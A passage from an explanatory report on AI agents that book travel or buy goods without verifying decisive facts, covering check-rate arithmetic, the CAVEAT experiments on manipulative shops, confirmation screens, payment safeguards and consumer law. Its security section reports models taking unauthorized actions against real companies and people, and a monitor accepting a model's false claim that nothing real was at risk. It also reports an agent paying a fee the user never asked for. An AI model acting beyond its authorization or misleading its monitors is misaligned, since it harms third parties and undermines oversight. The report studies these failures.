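Independence means that an agent that makes one check is no more or less likely to make the others. Real agents probably don't behave this way. An agent that treats a request as simple may skip several checks at once, and one that has started to investigate may make them all. If we don't assume independence, the averages are consistent with a wide range of results.

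| Checks | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, each made on 60% of trips | 0% | 22% | 60% |
| Ten, each made on 95% of trips | 50% | 60% | 95% |

For example, an agent might make each check 90% of the time on half of its trips and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 60%, but it makes all three checks on about 38% of trips. If a provider publishes only the average, users can't tell these cases apart. DeepPlanning showed the same effect on whole itineraries. Most of GPT-5.2's plans contained a mistake, even though its average score for common sense was high.

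A skipped check usually does no harm, and this makes the problem hard to notice from experience. Suppose each of the three conditions fails on 3% of trips, independently of everything else, and a check always reveals the failure in time. The share of trips that an unnoticed failure spoils is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.4 \times 0.03)^3 \approx 3.6\%.$$

An agent that never checked anything would spoil 8.7% of trips. After a few successful trips, a user couldn't tell the two agents apart and might reasonably trust either. Over ten trips, though, the first agent would have about a 30% chance of spoiling at least one. Users who stop reviewing bookings because nothing has gone wrong are relying on very little evidence.

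### Shops that show the full price late

The checks in this calculation are equally easy, but a commercial website may make some facts easier to find than others. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, built nine simulated marketplaces to see how agents cope with this. In each task, exactly one product best met the user's request. They ran the tasks once in a neutral shop and once in a shop with eight common sales techniques, including sponsored listings, signs of scarcity such as countdowns, and prices that appeared late. The products and their true prices were the same in both.

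Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time when the shops used sales techniques. All eight techniques were active at once, so the researchers call this a stress test, not an estimate of failures on real sites. Many of the poor purchases still met the user's basic requirements, so they were less serious than a trip to a closed museum.

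A narrower experiment comes closer to testing premature commitment. The search results showed the true price of a product's basic version, but the version the user had asked for cost more, and its price appeared only on the product's own page. Suppose a laptop appears at €890 in the results but costs €1,090 with the memory the user needs, while a competitor costs €990 with that memory included. An agent that compares only the first two prices it sees will buy the laptop that costs €100 more. On a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Terra made a poor purchase in 35 of 60 attempts, and each time it bought the product whose higher price appeared only on its own page.

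The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, also on a low setting, did better, buying the best product every time in the neutral shop and 83.3% of the time when prices appeared late. With all eight techniques active, more reasoning raised its success rate from 51.7% to 90.0%, so users who choose the cheapest or fastest setting may have less protection.

That advantage disappeared in a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. Sol on a high setting found the best product 90.0% of the time without the sales techniques and never with them. In all 50 failed attempts, it bought an acceptable product from the first page without looking further.

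Li and colleagues identified 23 cases in which an agent found the right product but rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging a decisive fact. More searching would not have fixed these errors, the most common of which was confusing the listed price with the price the user would pay.

The researchers also tested a remedy like the scaffolds in the previous section. The model wrote down the user's requirements before browsing, and before buying it could use a tool to check whether it had searched enough and whether any missing fact might change the choice. With all the sales techniques active, this raised Terra's success rate from 11.7% to 66.7%. Putting the same advice in the instructions raised it only to 30.0%, although those runs took nearly as long. Only developers can add these steps to most consumer assistants, though users can write better instructions.

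Users can at least tell an assistant which of their requirements matters most. When the researchers asked for a light laptop with a long battery life, Sol tended to favor whichever quality came first in the request, even though they hadn't ranked the two.

### Graver cases in security tests

Acting on an unchecked assumption can do far more harm than a wasted hotel booking. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, where their actions would have been harmless, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

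Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission and almost never checked. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added signs that permission was missing, the model went ahead much less often. Another model, which Anthropic used only internally, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped once it understood its mistake, though reruns suggested this was partly luck.

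Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the earlier work, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. This resembles the gap between verdicts and actions in SafeActBench. In reruns, clearer signs that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

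In July 2026, agents in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted this way.

The security cases only partly resemble the Berlin booking. The models in those cases had instructions to break into something, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The Berlin agent also hadn't looked up the museum, so it had no evidence to discount. The security cases are more like an agent reading the closure notice and booking anyway. Mythos 5's reruns show that a model can acknowledge possible harm and still go ahead, even when the stakes are high.

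Anthropic's findings offer only limited support for the idea that training rewards cause the problem. The company found biased reasoning in some of its reinforcement learning runs, but it didn't become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

In July, Anthropic said the models had believed they were in a simulation, based largely on the models' own statements. It now considers that conclusion too strong. One of its automated monitors made a similar mistake when it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at risk. A user who asks an assistant "Have you checked everything?" should therefore want to see the evidence as well as the answer.

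### What a confirmation has to show

The July version of OpenAI's instructions told users to check the website, the item or reservation, the date, the price and the action itself before approving an action. For the Berlin hotel, all of these are correct. The screen shows the cheap room near the museum in mid-March that the user asked for, so a careful user could read every line and still approve the wasted trip.

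The screen would help more if it also showed what the agent hadn't checked. Both versions below are invented.

| | Ordinary confirmation | More useful confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Room in Berlin, March 12–14, 2027 | Room in Berlin, March 12–14, 2027 |
| Price | €210, non-refundable | €210, non-refundable |
| Checked | Not shown | Room free at this price two minutes ago |
| Not checked | Not shown | Whether the Pergamonmuseum is open on March 13 |

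The last line is difficult to produce. An agent can't list a closure as unchecked if it never considered one, so a developer would need to add a separate step to identify what could make the booking useless. The screen would also have to leave out remote possibilities, or users would overlook the important one among dozens of others. If the screen listed the decisive unchecked condition for half of the bad bookings, and users acted on it 80% of the time, confirmation would stop 40% of the bad bookings.

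Payment companies are working on a different protection. In November, Mastercard, the travel technology company Travelport and two partners had an agent search for, book and pay for a real airline ticket, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The traveler approved a specific booking and amount, and the payment could go through only if the transaction matched them. The agent never received the card number. The companies presented this as a demonstration and gave no launch date.

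Such a system would stop an agent from buying a different flight or paying a higher fare than the traveler approved. It might have prevented Instinct's unauthorized restaurant fee if the restaurant had used it. It would not have prevented the Berlin purchases, because the payments would have matched what the user had approved. It also would not have detected that the museum had closed while the request was pending for three hours.

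The best time to catch the mistake may be before any payment is confirmed. Google designed Spark to show its plan after it receives a request, and tells users to review it. Users who know why they are traveling can notice that a plan reading "find trains, find hotels, book both" leaves out the museum. They can then add a specific check, such as asking for the museum's own opening dates before any payment. Unlike a general request to be careful, this gives them a page they can read.

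### Who pays for the wasted trip

If the user approves the booking anyway, the hotel has done nothing wrong, because it will provide the room it offered on the dates it offered. Byers explains that when a user books a hotel through Google's AI Mode, the hotel or booking platform is the official seller and handles customer service. A complaint about the museum would therefore go to a business that never promised anything about the museum.

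The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in Jake Moffatt's family, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterward. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused the refund, arguing that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal found that the airline had negligently given false information and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

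The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Berlin case differs in two ways. The user chose an assistant that belongs to neither the hotel nor the railway, so neither seller gave bad advice. The assistant also gave no false information about the museum. If it had reported that everything was ready for the museum visit, the user would have a stronger claim against the company that runs the assistant, although that company's terms might limit what it owes.

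General consumer law offers little help with this kind of purchase. European Union law gives people 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases, but not from a hotel stay on fixed dates or a train ticket. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as €288 spent on the wrong weekend.

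Regulators have done more about prices revealed late. Since May 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission has required sellers of short-term lodging and event tickets to show the full price up front. The rule might not cover the prices in the CAVEAT experiment, because the extra cost there came from the version the user wanted, not from a compulsory fee. It also applies to the seller's display, so an agent can still overlook a properly displayed price.

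Whether a card company refunds the money depends largely on whether the cardholder authorized the charge. In the United States, cardholders owe at most $50 for unauthorized credit card charges, but someone who gave an agent a card and approved a room would struggle to call the charge unauthorized. Instinct's user had a better case, since that user reportedly never asked for the table. According to Direct Message News, refund rules were written for cases where one person defrauds another, and the law on agents was written for agents that are humans or companies. Banks worry that customers who regret a purchase will blame the agent, according to Fortune.

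American Express has gone further than the law requires. In April 2026, it pledged to cover the cost of agents' mistakes, as Kubinec reports in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (2026). Such a promise is easiest to apply when the agent buys something the user didn't approve, which Mastercard's record of the user's approval would help to prove. For the Berlin weekend, though, that record would show that the user had agreed to the hotel, dates and price, so the user would probably have to bear the loss.
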